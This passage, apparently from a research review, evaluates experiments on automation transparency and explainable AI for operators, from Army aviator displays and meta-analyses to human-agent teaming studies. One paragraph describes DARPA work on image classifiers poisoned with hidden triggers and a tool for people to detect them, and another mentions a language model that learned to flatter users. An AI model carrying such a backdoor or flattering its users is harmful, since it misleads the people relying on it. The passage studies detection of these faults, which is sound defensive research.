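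Reading is also more likely to distract an operator in a control room than in the IMPACT task, where studying the two plans was most of the job. A control room operator who studies an agent's list of completed steps may miss a falling water level on another screen.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

The Army's newest experiment, completed in 2025, has the most negative conclusions. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 rated aviators (qualified military pilots) with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They concluded that transparent displays increased workload, that opaque ones produced better comprehension and projection, and that opaque displays should be the default in demanding operations.

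In a desktop simulation, the pilots responded to warning lights, set radios according to spoken instructions, kept a drifting circle on a target (the tracking task) and pumped fuel between tanks, all at the same time. Automation could take over any of the four tasks, performing at about 80 percent on three of them and 85 percent on tracking. The researchers chose these levels to match or slightly exceed a novice's performance, so handing over every task was not always the best choice.

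The system was meant to imitate adaptive automation, which takes on more work when a person is overloaded and gives it back when they have too little to do. A real system might estimate workload from signals such as heart rate. This one used workload scores that a model had calculated for each of 192 combinations of subtasks. The system chose a task to automate when the score rose above one threshold, and a task to return to the person when the score fell below another.

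Each pilot completed four 10-minute sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two kinds of handoff. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds, and it let the pilot adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. The opaque display lacked this panel but kept the switches for the automation. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed color to suggest a handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the system made the handoff and the pilot couldn't reverse it.

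The published averages support only part of the conclusion about displays:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload after the session, 0 to 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload during the session, 1 to 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
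| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |

Higher scores are better for every measure except workload. For the last two rows, Vogl and colleagues print negative numbers so that a higher value means more workload, and this table removes the minus signs.

The researchers report that comprehension was better with the opaque display. Most of the difference came from forced handoffs; with voluntary ones, the scores were close, at 0.85 and 0.82. Projection was better with the transparent display, averaging 0.63 across the two kinds of handoff, compared with about 0.29 for the opaque display. This difference was one of the largest effects in the study.

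The workload result has a similar problem. The overall test was significant, but it combined ten measures, so it could show that the displays differed without showing which one was harder to use. Pilots' own ratings barely differed between displays. Only two individual workload measures differed reliably, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the transparent display, according to the researchers' description of the scoring.

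A further analysis looked for the weighted combination of measures that best distinguished the two displays. For situation awareness, projection had a negative weight, so a lower projection score raised the total. The opaque display's higher totals therefore fit the table. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless took them as evidence that opacity improved projection, although their conclusion credits transparency with "supporting projection".

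The summary may be right and the table's labels or signs wrong. Until someone checks the original data, though, the study is poor evidence that transparency increased workload or harmed projection. The finding on comprehension is stronger. Pilots also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often when the panel was on the screen, which suggests that it competed for their attention.

The results for handoffs are more consistent. When pilots controlled the handoffs, they understood the situation better and did much better on the radio task. They also spent less time watching the fuel task while the automation ran it. The researchers count this as better-calibrated trust, but the automation was only about 80 percent reliable, so some of the checks they skipped might have been useful. Trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference.

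### Why the aviator study is hard to compare with SAT experiments

Even if the workload finding were sound, it would not contradict Mercado's result. The IMPACT participants used the display to judge a recommendation, whereas the aviators were doing up to four jobs by hand and the panel was one more thing to look at. The panel was also separate from the displays for those jobs, as in the third nuclear experiment.

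The panel's content was different too. It mainly showed pilots a model's estimate of how busy they were and when the system would act on that estimate, not how well the automation was tuning the radio. This is closer to Lyons's proposal that a robot should show what it has detected about its operator than to an explanation of why one vehicle was chosen over another. The panel also added controls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the information.

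The opaque display corresponds roughly to the basic display in the SAT experiments, since pilots could still see the automation's switches. The study therefore compared some information with more, and it offers no evidence about the effects of hiding the automation completely.

The two lines of research also measured different kinds of success. Mercado's study scored whether participants were right to accept each plan. In the aviator study, pilots could accept or refuse voluntary handoffs but not forced ones, and the researchers did not report whether each choice was correct. That study's results therefore can't show whether transparency helped pilots decide when to use the automation, which is the main benefit claimed for transparency.

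Some of the awareness questions could also favor one condition. For one comprehension question, pilots had to say which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which gave an obvious advantage to those who had operated the switches themselves. For one projection question, they had to say how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with predicting what automation will do.

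Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the extra information on request, or during training and quieter phases of flight. Their experiment did not test this design, but it is a reasonable one to test next. They also acknowledge that the simulation lacked the stress and complexity of a real mission, and that real systems offer more choices than full transparency or none.

### Seventeen experiments sorted by the operator's job

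van de Merwe and colleagues tried to find a pattern by sorting studies according to what participants had to do. They screened 1,575 articles from the years 2000 to early 2021 and kept 17. The earliest dated from 2014, so controlled research on this kind of transparency is fairly new.

| Participant's job | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate, with mixed effects on speed | No change | Only one study, with mixed results |
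| Supervise and step in | 5 | Usually better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment | Lower or unchanged in most studies, higher in one | Better or unchanged |
| Only watch | 6 | Little evidence | Mixed | Mixed |

Accuracy improved most consistently when participants judged proposals. This agrees with the Australian finding that extra information helps when there is advice to evaluate. When participants only watched, researchers often had no performance to measure because the participants didn't have to use what they learned.

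Some results in the table could count for or against transparency. In one experiment, airline pilots checked a flight planner's proposed diversions less often when the planner was more transparent. This saves time if the plans are sound but is dangerous if the pilots miss a bad one.

Twelve of the 17 studies tested people without expertise in the job, usually students or local residents, and only four tested experts. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. A review that counts how many studies found an improvement can give a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and may treat a small study's failure to detect an effect as evidence that there isn't one. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to make a more rigorous numerical comparison, but too many of the studies left out the necessary statistics.

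Situation awareness was harder to measure. In one study, participants' SAGAT scores improved but their ratings of their own awareness did not. Someone can feel equally well informed with two displays and still answer more questions correctly with one of them.

### What researchers count as a level

The five studies in Bhaskara all added information in steps, but the information added at each step differed between studies. This is a more basic problem for reviewers who ask whether "more transparency" helps.

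| Study | Starting display | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado, vehicle plans | Basic plan | Reasons | Uncertainty | None |
| Stowers, vehicle plans | Plan and reasons | Projected success | Uncertainty | None |
| Selkowitz, robotic mule | Status and location | Reasons | Predicted outcomes | Uncertainty |
| Wright, convoy route | Recommended change | Reasons | Age of the report | None |
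| Wright, soldiers' route | Colored routes | Reasons | Effect on total resources | None |

The second addition to the display was uncertainty in two studies, a prediction in two others and a timestamp in one. Adding uncertainty greatly improved correct rejection in Mercado's study, while adding a timestamp increased wrong acceptances in Wright's convoy study. These results are compatible, because people may benefit from knowing what an agent is unsure about and still be confused by the age of a report. They will look contradictory to a reviewer who labels both displays "high transparency".

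Stowers's simplest display already gave reasons, which had produced a large gain in Mercado's study. A smaller improvement over that display wouldn't show that transparency works less well, because all participants may already have had the most useful information.

Two displays with the same content can differ in quality. The nuclear operators did well with information placed next to the equipment and badly with information on separate screens. If a study reports only that operators were given "reasons" or "projections", a reviewer can't tell whether the operators could find this information in time.

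### Averaging the effects

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from several studies and can give more weight to the more precise ones. Sargent, Walter and Wickens pooled 81 studies in 2023, far more than van de Merwe and colleagues had reviewed. Rajabiyazdi, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, notes that Sargent and colleagues did not specify a basis for comparing those studies. Pooling more studies gives a more precise average, but that average may be hard to interpret if it combines studies of displaying a timestamp with studies of displaying a forecast.

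Rajabiyazdi's own meta-analysis, part of a 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, was stricter. It began with 46 eligible experiments and grouped them by whether the transparent display added one, two or more than two types of information. Thirty measured task performance, but only ten fit the comparison for a single added type.

The size of each effect was expressed as Cohen's d:

d = (average score with the information − average score without it) / standard deviation

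A value of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Rajabiyazdi then used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to another. The model estimates the average effect, M, and how widely the true effects are spread around it, τ. Designers of a new system are most interested in the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in another comparable study will probably fall:

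prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the uncertainty in the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. Suppose ten studies give an average gain of 0.4, with SE = 0.15 and τ = 0.4. The average gain probably lies between about 0.1 and 0.7, so transparency helps on average. But the prediction interval, with t about 2.3, is wider, from about −0.6 to 1.4, so a designer who adds the information to another display could make performance moderately worse or improve it greatly.

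The real evidence was weaker than in this example. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from the ten studies that transparency improves performance even on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since ten varied studies can easily fail to establish a modest benefit, and losses in some tasks could offset large gains in others.

Rajabiyazdi's grouping of the studies leaves part of the problem with levels unsolved. It holds constant how many types of information designers added, but not which types, so giving an agent's reasons and giving its predictions would both count as one addition. The average therefore shows whether adding one more type of information helps, while a designer is more likely to want to know whether operators need to see the agent's reasons.

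Rajabiyazdi also grouped the ten studies by the number of tasks participants did and the skill required. This is a sensible way to look for the conditions in which transparency helps, but some groups contained only one or two studies. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or whether researchers had been less likely to publish disappointing results. The analysis also covered only task performance, leaving trust, workload and situation awareness for later.

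Rajabiyazdi concluded that there was "little evidence" that transparency is a principle that applies across systems, which is compatible with the large gains in the IMPACT experiment. That experiment gives a program office a reasonable basis for showing an agent's reasoning and uncertainty when an operator has to approve its plans. It gives much less basis for expecting the same benefit from a separate panel in a busy cockpit, and the office would need to test that panel with pilots doing their usual work.

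## Experiments on explanations of model outputs

Participants in experiments on explanations usually have less to do than pilots or control room operators. They see one case at a time, such as a photo or a loan application, with a model's output and perhaps some reasons for it, and then make a decision. Nothing changes while they read. An explanation that doesn't help under these conditions is unlikely to help a crew that is also flying an aircraft, and one that does help still needs to be tested with a crew.

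### DARPA's 12,700 participants

About 12,700 people took part in the DARPA program's studies. About 10,800 of them did so unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 or so in person or over Zoom. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021), a set of slides by the program's second manager, lists the main lessons.

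Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases. Measurements could also change over time, so one short session may not reliably predict how people will use a system after a month.

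The slides give no effect sizes for these lessons and cite only one report for them, from May 2019, about two years before the program ended. The lessons are best read as a summary of experience with many different tasks.

These experiments apply only partly to crews. About 85 percent of the participants worked without a researcher watching, which makes it hard to tell whether they were paying attention. Large online samples can show whether people in general understand a heat map or which of two explanations they prefer, but not whether a trained operator would have time to read either explanation while answering a radio. "Supervised" means only that a researcher watched the session, so the 1,900 supervised participants were not necessarily operators.

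Some of the studies involved professionals. Rutgers and GE Healthcare tested software that looks for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, and explains its answer by showing similar images with and without the condition. The radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting the condition itself. They had learned how the software behaved, which was one of DARPA's aims, but being able to predict its answer doesn't tell a doctor whether the patient has a collapsed lung.

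UC Berkeley's team let people advise a self-driving car through written rules. According to Turek, this made the car safer and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. The advice could supply knowledge about the world that the software had not learned. It also gave people some control over the car, which an explanation does not.

### Reviewing an agent's decisions after a game

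Oregon State's team studied the kind of after-the-fact review that DARPA planned for its autonomy problem. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments with strategy games, the first of which had disappointing results.

In that experiment, 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack with a tank. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Afterward, participants described how they thought the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. Participants also tried to predict each of 14 decisions. Their success varied widely between decisions in every group, and no group showed evidence of improving with practice.

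The researchers came to think that participants were struggling with two jobs at once, because they had to understand the agent and also work out how to study it. They took a solution from the US Army, which had developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help units learn from exercises. Their version, After-Action Review for AI, has seven steps:

1. A facilitator describes the task.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
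3. For one decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent identifies what did happen.
5. The assessor describes why it happened.
6. The assessor records what they learned, then repeats steps 3 to 6 for the next decision.
7. The assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

In the software version, assessors predicted what should happen before watching, so they would think about the right action instead of accepting whatever the agent did. The explanation was a tree of the actions the agent had considered and the results it expected from each. An assessor could see from the tree that the agent had misjudged which units its opponent would buy.

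The team then tested whether the procedure helped people find ten known flaws in an agent's reasoning. The participants had played strategy games but had no training in AI. Those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, and those who did not reported 6.3. A higher share of the first group's reports was also correct. Guessing more would usually turn up more of the real flaws, but it would not raise that share.

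Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the procedure. This is good evidence that people get more out of explanations when they have a structured way to use them, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The experiment tested whether people found flaws, but not whether they then delegated more wisely.

### Adding reasons to a prediction

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison with 300 Mechanical Turk workers. Two of the researchers on the study worked at the Army Research Laboratory.

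Half of the participants read facts about a person and judged whether the person's income was high or low. The other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw only a prediction, and some saw a prediction with a rule that explained it. The rules came from anchor LIME, a method related to LIME that looks for a few facts sufficient to determine the model's prediction. For example, a rule might be that the model predicts a high income for any married person with a doctorate, whatever the other facts are. Each participant made 50 decisions after 10 practice ones and learned after each whether it was correct.

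The averages for people in this table come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which later included the experiment.

| Task | Person alone | With prediction | With prediction and rule | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 64% | 64% | 60% | 69% |

On the income task, the prediction clearly helped, but the further gain from the rule was small enough that it could be due to chance. On the reoffending task, Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups, although the averages in the table suggest the rules may have done some harm.

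Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. Explanations did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and the other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. Of the 14, 10 saw no explanations.

Without the middle group, the researchers would have seen a gain of nine percentage points for income between the first and third columns, and might have credited all of it to the explanations.

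Rajabiyazdi, whose meta-analysis of transparency experiments found little evidence of a general benefit, also ran an experiment on explanations. *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System* describes a test in which 24 students used software for condition-based maintenance, which means servicing equipment when data suggest it needs attention instead of on a fixed schedule. The software explained its output with feature weights and decision rules. The experiment found no evidence that giving such a rationale improved performance or reliance.

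With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A related conference paper calls the subject "automation transparency (i.e., seeing-into)", but feature weights and rules are standard XAI content. The result is therefore weak evidence against a type of explanation and hardly any evidence against a SAT display. A reviewer who sorted studies by the word in the title would nevertheless group this study with the IMPACT experiments.

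*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases and decided which to approve. Some saw only the model's score, while others also saw explanations from LIME, SHAP (which divides an output among the inputs, as in the earlier example of Drone 3) or Tree Interpreter. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions. This makes it less convincing to blame poor results among students and online workers on a lack of knowledge about how to use explanations.

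In a second study, participants matched documents in a simplified version of choosing reviewers for a scientific paper. Most of those who saw words highlighted by popular XAI methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Highlighting passages that the two documents had in common improved decisions. These highlights depended on the documents and not on how the model had scored them, so they did not explain the model. People did better with information about the task than with information about the model. Similarly, an operator might learn more from a map of the patrol area than from the weights behind a route.

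### Averages across many experiments

Schemmer and colleagues searched for experiments like these and found nine articles with comparable data. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did the same with 27 articles. The effects are standardized differences in accuracy, which can be read like Cohen's d.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
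|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals. The two analyses share some studies, so they aren't independent evidence, but in both, most of the benefit comes from the prediction. In the larger analysis, the confidence interval for the average effect of explanations barely excludes zero. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an effect of 0.09 would have been about one percentage point, or half a decision out of 50. Researchers comparing two groups would need about 3,900 people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

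Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Without the highest-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. A developer can't expect to fix a disappointing explanation just by switching between these types.

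Part of the problem is deciding what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence ratings, such as a note that the AI is 70 percent sure. Haag sometimes treated them as part of the basic AI output against which explanations were compared. In the IMPACT experiments, information about the agent's uncertainty gave the largest improvement in rejecting bad advice. If confidence ratings have a similar effect, how they are classified could change the apparent value of explanations.

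Average accuracy can also hide a change in how readily people accept advice. Schemmer and colleagues describe two experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. One used book reviews, beer reviews and law school admission questions, and the other involved choosing insulin doses. When an AI is mostly reliable, accepting its answers more readily can raise overall accuracy without better judgment, as with interface X in the earlier example. A small average gain could therefore come from either readier acceptance or better judgment.

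Some experiments found a large benefit. When people judged whether photographed meals were high in fat, they were right about 47 percent of the time alone, 68 percent with AI predictions, and 74 percent when the predictions came with explanations. Example-based explanations helped people notice the AI's errors, but people preferred and trusted rule-based ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a stricter test, pooling 106 experiments and comparing people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average the combination did worse, with an effect size of −0.23. This is compatible with the other analyses. In the income task, for example, people given predictions and rules scored 73 percent, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI. Combinations tended to beat both when the person alone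 was better than the AI alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation did not account for the differences in results between studies.

### Whether people learn from their mistakes

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this picture is too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. In their reanalysis of Vaccaro and colleagues' data, a typical study had one session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were correct. A participant could read 30 explanations without learning which kinds accompany wrong answers.

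When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect of −0.31. When they had both, the estimate was 0.30, but it came from only 24 results and its range included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This is a plausible account of why explanations so often fail, but the evidence for it is indirect. No study in the collection varied whether people received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment on income and reoffending is also a counterexample, because its participants received feedback after every decision and the explanations still had no conclusive benefit.

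If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations are more useful in training than on a mission. An operator who rejects a suggested route rarely finds out whether it would have been safe, whereas a simulator can show what would have happened. The Oregon State procedure also has people compare their predictions with what happened. Haag excluded studies in which people received explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. The small average effect therefore applies to explanations that people read while deciding, and does not measure how well explanations work in an after-action review.

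In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments and concluded that the field still lacks a clear account of how explanations change users' perceptions, how those perceptions change users' behavior, and what outcomes follow in practice.

### When an explanation is partly wrong

Researchers often judge explanation methods by faithfulness, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants.

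Each participant looked at line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A graph belonged to class A if one section contained a peak, and to class B if that section contained a dip. The rest of the line had random peaks and dips of similar size, so participants needed a heat map to find the section that mattered. The heat map covered exactly the right section for some participants, but for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place.

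Participants practiced on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answer for 20 more. Guessing would have given a score of 50 percent. Afterward, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Heat map in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
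| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, since most of the benefit had disappeared at 70 percent. Making the heat map even less faithful had little further effect. The difference between 100 and 85 percent could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether small improvements in faithfulness are worth the effort.

Even with a perfectly placed heat map, many participants were still guessing. Some scored very well, but others stayed near 50 percent, and fewer than a third could name the pattern. A heat map shows people where to look, but they still have to work out what they are looking at. Faithfulness therefore seems necessary for understanding but far from sufficient.

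Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI only when the heat map was completely correct. With a flawed heat map, people who felt they understood the AI were no more likely to predict it well than those who didn't.

The exact percentages apply to this artificial task, which Baer and colleagues designed so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A radiologist might know enough to notice that a heat map highlights the wrong part of a lung, and ignore the map. An operator looking at unfamiliar sensor data would be in much the same position as the participants.

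### Finding faults in a model

Supporters of explainable AI can reply that most of these experiments involve the wrong users. An explanation that doesn't help someone decide about one loan may still help an engineer find out what is wrong with the software. For example, LIME explanations showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting".

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows how to test this claim by treating debugging as a separate decision. In the paper, a developer uses explanations to choose a new version of a model, and the measure of success is that version's accuracy on new data. A researcher auditing a language model must decide something different, such as which error in the training data caused the model to flatter its users. A method that does well on either test could still be useless to a loan officer.

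DARPA's program produced some evidence of this kind. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier by training it to misclassify any picture that contains a certain trigger, such as a patch of color. Carnegie Mellon developed a tool that lets a person create altered images, look for possible triggers in them and test each one. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool identified poisoned classifiers better than automated systems did alone. The work also showed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. The comparison doesn't show how well a person would have done with simpler tools.

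Explanations may also help people without technical training. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts used similar examples to judge whether a model had classified items correctly. They judged correctly 70 percent of the time when a new method chose the examples, compared with 65 percent for a standard method. This result favors one kind of explanation over another, but it doesn't show that either is better than none.

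Chen and Talwalkar also cite contrary evidence from a 2022 paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations may be ineffective at revealing false patterns that nobody already suspects. This is a serious limitation for engineers, since the faults nobody suspects are the most likely to reach deployed systems.

Still, debugging requires less of explanations than operating does. An engineer can read 200 explanations over a week, check each suspicion against test data and retrain the model after finding one false pattern. The other 199 explanations can be useless without doing much harm. An operator has only the explanation for the recommendation on the screen and usually no way to check it before deciding.

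## Experiments on explanations within human-agent teams

When a person and an agent share a task, the task goes on while the person reads an explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the use of explanations in such teams underdeveloped and suggests judging it by whether the team completes its task and how long it takes. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) measure more in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, which compares explanations in a simulator by their effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring all five is worthwhile because an explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

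### Building a house with a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. A software robot collected and crafted materials, and a person used them to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees that the researchers had written, so they could show its reasoning exactly. One display gave no information about the robot's decisions, another stated in a short phrase what it had decided to do, and a third showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

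In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted to ask SAGAT questions. Neither kind of explanation improved perception, probably because all participants could already see the game from the robot's point of view. Both kinds improved comprehension, and the tree also improved projection.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their times for building the same house alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the other 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They also did worse when the display showed the robot's guess about what they were doing as well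 as its own decisions.

The tree produced the best situation awareness in the first experiment but made neither group faster in the second. Participants in the first experiment only watched, so they could study the tree, whereas those in the second also had to build a house. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped.

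Participants still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, even though both ran the same program.

The difference between experts and novices needs confirming, since the researchers divided a small sample after seeing how fast people built. The meaning of the result for novices also depends on what counts as an explanation. A phrase stating the robot's chosen action is level 1 information in the SAT model, and Verhagen would call it transparency. The only speed gain in this XAI experiment therefore came from information that human factors researchers would put on an ordinary status display.

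### An icon or an answer

A simulated search-and-rescue experiment varied transparency and explanation separately. About 60 people watched recorded video from a robot searching a partly collapsed building. They reported victims and hazards, and whenever the robot stopped, they had up to a minute to work out why. An experimenter played the robot in a text chat.

Participants with the transparent display had a live map and icons that showed, for example, a low battery or a robot stuck in a doorway. The others had a static map of the planned route. Participants in the explanation conditions could type any question about the mission, such as why the robot had stopped, and get an answer. The rest got answers only about the robot's location.

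| Information available | Situation awareness, compared with the least informed group | Workload, compared with the least informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Live map and icons | Higher | Lower |
| Answers to any mission question | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Both | Higher | Lower |

Participants did better with either icons or answers than when they had to guess, but the three better-informed groups did not differ reliably from one another on either measure. The researchers suggested that explanations may be essential for situation awareness in uncertain tasks, but these comparisons give no firm reason to prefer answers to icons. Their awareness score also included points for finding victims and diagnosing stoppages, so it is closer to a performance score than to SAGAT.

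The icons and the chat conveyed much of the same information. For example, a participant could learn that the robot was stuck by seeing a yellow icon or by asking "Are you stuck?" The experiment therefore partly compared two ways of delivering the same fact. Participants with icons had to notice a change, while those with the chat had to think of the right question.

A language model could now answer such questions without a hidden experimenter. But the experimenters knew what was wrong with the robot, so this experiment can't show how people would cope with a fluent but false answer.

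### When teammates depend on each other

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) tested whether the effects of a robot's communication depend on how interdependent the robot and its human teammate are. Someone who has to carry the next victim out with the robot will probably care why it skipped a room, while someone with a separate job may not.

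Seventy-two people each worked with a virtual robot to find eight victims in nine areas and deliver them in a set order. The robot was silent for some participants. For others, it either reported what it was doing or also gave its reasons. A fourth version adapted its messages to time pressure and relevance.

Each participant did the task twice. In the version with low interdependence, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. In the other version, they shared all eight. The robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell the children apart, so it needed help.

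People generally trusted a communicating robot more than a silent one and found it easier to understand, with no evidence that it increased their workload. When interdependence was high, only the version that always gave its reasons improved situation awareness over the silent one. This is some of the best evidence that giving an agent's reasons can help more than only reporting what it is doing.

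The robot's reasons also made people rely on it more, which is good only if they relied on it when it was right. Among the main results, the drop in team performance came from interdependence rather than the robot's communication style. High interdependence also lowered trust and raised workload, but it strengthened the link between situation awareness and performance.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to interdependence itself, because the researchers had also removed the division of labor and given the robot new limitations. People may have trusted the robot less because it could do less.

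A later experiment in Verhagen's 2026 thesis found preliminary evidence that people calibrate their trust in an agent more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with it. A likely reason is that they see directly whether the agent does its share. In another experiment, on morally sensitive decisions, people took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences, and they preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy.

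Verhagen also designed a self-driving firefighting robot that explains the intermediate destinations it proposes. It is meant for smoke-filled buildings, where steering by camera is difficult. Its explanations are about the next part of the route, so a firefighter can use them during the search.

### Faithful explanations of changing intentions

An agent can report its current intention accurately and still mislead a teammate. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) found this problem in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that researchers use to test how well agents cooperate with people. The agent had learned to play by trial and error. A manager component chose a subtask, such as picking up an onion, and another component carried it out.

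The explanations came directly from the manager's choices, so they are faithful in a way that explanations from a separate model may not be. Players in a pilot test found continuous messages overwhelming, so the final version sent messages mainly when they were useful, such as when the player was in the way, and at most once every six seconds. In a typical message, the agent announced that it was going to fetch a dish.

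Thirty-eight people played four 80-second games with the agent. Fourteen got no explanations, 14 got them as text and ten heard them spoken.

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 114 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 points | 9.3 points |

Both differences could be due to chance. Fernandes and Sardinha see the second as a hint that explanations help people adapt to an agent. But straight lines fitted to these averages would rise from about 118 to 132 points without explanations, and from about 100 to 128 with them. The players with explanations may have started badly and then caught up, which is less encouraging than faster learning.

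Speech had one clear effect, which was to weaken the bond players felt with the agent. On a 7-point scale, players who heard explanations rated this bond 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who got text and 4.7 for those who got no explanations. Text may have done less harm partly because it was easy to miss; one player noticed the messages only in the last game.

The manager made a new choice at every step of the game, so the agent could announce one action and then do another. A player who read the messages closely complained that the agent would say it was going to do A "and then did B or C". Each message was true when the agent sent it, but players took it as a commitment. Fernandes and Sardinha think this mismatch weakened the bond, although they say poor synthetic voices may have contributed.

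Better wording wouldn't solve this, because a person coordinating with an agent needs to know what it will do for at least the next few seconds, and this agent had no plan that lasted so long. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore propose changing the agent so that it keeps to a choice for longer and takes account of the person's goals. Some players also wanted to influence the agent, and one pointed out that they couldn't tell it to act differently. In the terms of coactive design, the agent lacked directability.

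### How much an explanation should contain

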